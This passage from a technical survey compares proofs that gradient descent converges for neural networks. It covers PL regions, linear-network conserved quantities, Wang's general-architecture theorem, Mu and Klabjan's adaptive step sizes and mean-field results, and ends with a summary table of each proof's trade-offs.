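A width of n is enough for convergence if the initial weights are specially chosen, for example with the second weight matrix set to zero and the later weights large. The zeros prevent the large weights from increasing the initial error, as in Chatterjee's construction. LeCun's Gaussian initialisation requires a width of order n².

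A conference reviewer of *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* noted that its proof, like the kernel proofs, needs the weights to stay close to their initial values, but for a different reason. The weights must stay in a region where the first layer's outputs remain independent and the later matrices keep full rank. The kernel matrix can change, and the linear approximation at initialisation does not hold in every case the theorem covers.

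### Regions with an assumed eigenvalue

Aich and colleagues defined a locally Polyak–Łojasiewicz region as a set of weights where the inequality holds relative to the lowest loss in that set. They proved that a region of radius r around the start has this property if

λ_start − C·r > 0.

Here λ_start is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix divided by n, and C bounds how fast this scaled matrix changes with distance. If gradient descent stays in the region and the step size is small enough, the loss converges linearly to the region's minimum. The proof's intermediate inequality is stronger than this conclusion because it compares the gradient with the loss itself, so the loss must tend to zero under the same assumptions.

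Aich and colleagues take the width condition, of order H³, from their earlier work on locally quasi-convex regions, where the loss has limited downward curvature and the downhill direction points at least partly towards any lower point. At this width, the earlier theorem gives such a region around the start and guarantees that the weights stay in it, but only if the step size decays like t^(−1/3), and the convergence it proves is slower than linear. The new theorem uses a constant step size, so it has to assume that the weights stay in the region. It also has to assume that λ_start is positive, which a width of order H³ does not ensure when there are more examples than weights. Aich and colleagues also corrected a sign error in the earlier definition of the region.

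Chatterjee's criterion could replace the assumption that the weights stay in the region. If 2L(0) is below r² times the remaining eigenvalue, λ_start − C·r, the path is too short to leave the region. A larger r gives the path more room but reduces the remaining eigenvalue.

The MNIST experiments do not test the guaranteed rate directly. The training set had 11,982 images, but Aich and colleagues measured the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on a subset of 100, after dividing the matrix by 100. This eigenvalue fell from 0.079 to 0.062 in about 15 steps and then stayed almost constant. Adding examples cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue of the undivided matrix, so for the full training set, dividing by 11,982 gives a smallest eigenvalue of at most about 0.0005.

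At the experiment's step size of 0.001, the theorem could then guarantee at best that the loss halves every 1.3 million steps. In the experiment, the gap between the current and final loss halved about every 46 steps. This faster decay must come from the parts of the error along eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues.

### A conserved quantity in linear networks

In two-layer linear networks, the weights can move far while the loss still falls linearly to its global minimum. The earlier model with output ab has the number a² + b² as its kernel matrix. When it is trained with gradient flow on one example with input 1 and label y, a and b change at rates −ub and −ua, so a² − b² stays constant. The kernel therefore never falls below |a² − b²|, however far the weights move.

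If training starts from a = 2 and b = 0 with y = 100, the difference a² − b² is 4, so the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−8t). The weights end near a = 10.1 and b = 9.9, and the kernel grows from 4 to about 200. The initial weights alone guarantee this minimum rate, even though the training is far from lazy.

Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent*, proved a matrix version for finite steps. Their network multiplies two weight matrices, with a hidden layer wide enough not to restrict the product. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex as a function of the product. With finite steps, the corresponding difference between the two matrices is no longer exactly constant, but suitable step sizes keep it close to its initial value. This controls the constants in the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality and in the bound on the loss after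 each step.

This argument requires a linear activation, and a network with a linear activation cannot fit arbitrary labels on more than d inputs. With a nonlinear activation, the slopes change during training, and the conserved difference no longer determines the smallest eigenvalue.

### General architectures

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers networks built from feedforward, convolutional and attention blocks, including transformers that normalise the input to each block. The blocks must be analytic, and their values and derivatives must grow at most polynomially in the weights. The inputs must come from a joint distribution with a density, so with probability one no two are identical.

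The only width condition applies to a single layer. For almost every setting of the weights from that layer onwards, there must be some set of n inputs to the layer for which the gradients of all the outputs are linearly independent. A feedforward block near the output meets this condition if its hidden width exceeds nd, because each output in Wang's setting has d components. For CIFAR10-sized data, nd is about 154 million. Mu and Klabjan compare this requirement with their own and call it "highly unrealistic", though looser than some of the kernel conditions.

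Because the blocks are analytic, one favourable set of inputs is enough to show that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix K(t) is positive for almost all weights and inputs. Wang proved that this eigenvalue is positive at every step, provided that we exclude a set of starting points with zero volume and finitely many step sizes, and allow a tiny rescaling of the blocks. The eigenvalue can still tend to zero, so the loss falls at every step, but a linear rate is not guaranteed.

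Wang also needs the weights to stay bounded. He assumes that, wherever the gradient is longer than a tolerance ε,

∇L(θ)·(θ − θ*) ≥ −ρ|∇L(θ)|²

for some stationary point θ* and constant ρ. This limits how strongly a gradient step can push the weights away from θ*. One step increases their squared distance from θ* by at most (2ηρ + η²)|∇L|². Since every step also lowers the loss by an amount proportional to η|∇L|², the initial loss limits the total increase.

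By the theorem, gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient has length at most ε. The theorem's condition always holds on a ball of radius R with ρ = R/ε, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The required radius also depends on ρ, but when ε is small, some R of order L(0)/ε satisfies both requirements. The assumption is therefore mild, but a smaller ε can require a larger ball and much smaller steps.

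A separate theorem shows that every stationary point outside a set of zero volume is a global minimum. Outside that set, the kernel matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue, so the gradient can be zero only where the loss is zero.

This does not imply that training finds one, because the weights can approach the exceptional set from outside. A model with one weight w and output w³ − w² shows the problem, although it is not one of Wang's networks. It fits a single training example with label 1 exactly at w ≈ 1.47. Its kernel, (3w² − 2w)², is zero only at w = 0 and w = 2/3, which form the exceptional set. Yet gradient flow from any start below 2/3 converges to w = 0, where the loss is ½.

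### Any width, data and initial weights

In *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, Mu and Klabjan removed the remaining conditions on the width and data. The activations must be Lipschitz and smooth and grow at most linearly, and the loss must be a smooth function of the outputs. Softplus, tanh, GELU and SiLU satisfy these conditions, as does squared loss.

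Even with these activations, the loss has no global bound on its curvature, because each layer's weights multiply the effect of changes in the layers below. Mu and Klabjan proved that the change in the gradient between two sets of weights is at most their distance times a polynomial of degree 2H in the lengths of the two weight vectors. They chose a step size that shrinks accordingly:

η_t = 1 / [ρ(1 + √L(t)) (1 + |θ_t| + … + |θ_t|^(2H))],

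where ρ is now a constant that depends on the architecture, the size of the inputs and the loss function. Every step then lowers the loss by at least η_t|∇L|²/(2H + 2), so the sum of η_t|∇L|² over all steps is finite.

The convergence rate depends on how fast the weights can grow. Suppose their length grows like t^c, so the step size shrinks like t^(−2Hc). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the distance travelled in T steps is at most a constant times the square root of the sum of the step sizes, which is of order T^((1−2Hc)/2). This is consistent with growth like T^c only if c is at most 1/(2H + 2). The step sizes then add up to at least order T^(1/(H+1)), and

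smallest |∇L|² in the first T steps ≤ constant / T^(1/(H+1)).

Reducing this bound by a factor of 100 takes 10,000 times as many steps with one hidden layer and 100 million times as many with three. If the weights stay bounded, a constant step size gives the faster rate 1/T at any depth.

The guarantee does not bound the final loss. A tanh network with no biases and all weights at zero has zero gradient, so it satisfies the theorem immediately without fitting any non-zero label. The Lipschitz and smoothness conditions control the size of each step, but ensuring that the gradient vanishes only at zero loss requires a further condition, such as a positive smallest eigenvalue.

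The step size used in the proof is also tiny. It starts at no more than about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ for a scalar-output tanh network with three hidden layers of 512 units, squared loss, CIFAR10-sized inputs with values up to 1, and LeCun's initialisation. In their experiments, Mu and Klabjan kept the step size's dependence on the weights and the loss but replaced the other constants with a tuned factor. On CIFAR10, training was faster and more stable with this adaptive step size than with comparable constant ones.

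They also trained networks whose layers shared weights, to separate the effect of depth from that of the number of weights. Deeper networks generally converged more slowly, as the bound suggests. The exception was the network with one hidden layer, whose loss fell quickly and then levelled off at a higher value than the others. Its weights kept growing over 1,000 epochs, although its loss had almost stopped changing. The weights may have been approaching a stationary point at infinity, which is behaviour that proofs confining the weights to a ball cannot describe.

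### Infinite width and other training methods

Mean-field proofs multiply the sum over the m hidden units by 1/m, which lets the units' weights change substantially during training. The output is then a linear function of the distribution of those weights. *Large deviations of one-hidden-layer neural networks* (2024) explains that this turns training into a convex problem over probability distributions. In the limit of infinite width and infinitely small steps, the distribution follows a Wasserstein gradient flow, which moves probability continuously through the space of weights.

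Convexity alone does not guarantee that training reaches a global minimum. It concerns mixtures of distributions, and mixing can place probability far from where it was, whereas training can only move it there gradually. The flow can get stuck, as it does when ReLU networks with small initial weights are trained on three data points in a shallow V, even at infinite width. Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that, under regularity conditions, if the units initially cover all directions and the flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. Their theorem gives no convergence rate and no finite width that suffices.

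Another option is to change the training method. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (Zheng, Wang and Yang, 2026) analyses a network of fixed size trained on a sequence of subproblems, each of which lowers the objective while penalising changes in the network's function. A Gauss–Newton-type flow solves each subproblem, rescaling the gradient to account for how the weights affect the outputs. The convergence rate for each subproblem does not depend on the conditioning of the tangent kernel.

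The method requires a strongly convex objective in function space, a non-degenerate relation between weights and outputs, and a solution to each subproblem near the current weights. It converges to a neighbourhood of the minimum whose size depends partly on how well the network can approximate each step. Zheng and colleagues assume a bound on this approximation error, so the result does not show that a given architecture can fit arbitrary labels.

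### What each proof gives up

The table covers the results for gradient descent and gradient flow.

| Result | Dropped | Required or lost in return | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee | Large width; random weights; global bounds on slope and curvature | Linearly independent inputs, so n ≤ d; increasing activations; a special positive start | Zero loss at a linear rate |
| *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* | Large width after the first hidden layer | First hidden layer of width n or n², depending on the start; narrowing layers; slope bounded away from zero | Zero loss at a linear rate |
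| Aich and colleagues | An explicit width condition in n | Positive initial eigenvalue, slow kernel change and confinement, all assumed | Linear convergence to the region's minimum |
| Xu and colleagues | Large width; weights close to their start | Linear activation, so the network can fit only linear functions | Global minimum at a linear rate |
| Wang | Large width in every layer; a nearly constant kernel | One very wide layer; analytic blocks; no uniform rate | Gradient of length at most ε |
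| Mu and Klabjan | All conditions on width, depth, data and initial weights | Step size that shrinks as the weights grow; no bound on the final loss | Smallest squared gradient falls as T^(−1/(H+1)) |
| Mean-field theorem of Chizat and Bach | Weights close to their start | Infinite width; infinitely small steps; convergence of the flow assumed; no rate | Global minimum in the limit |
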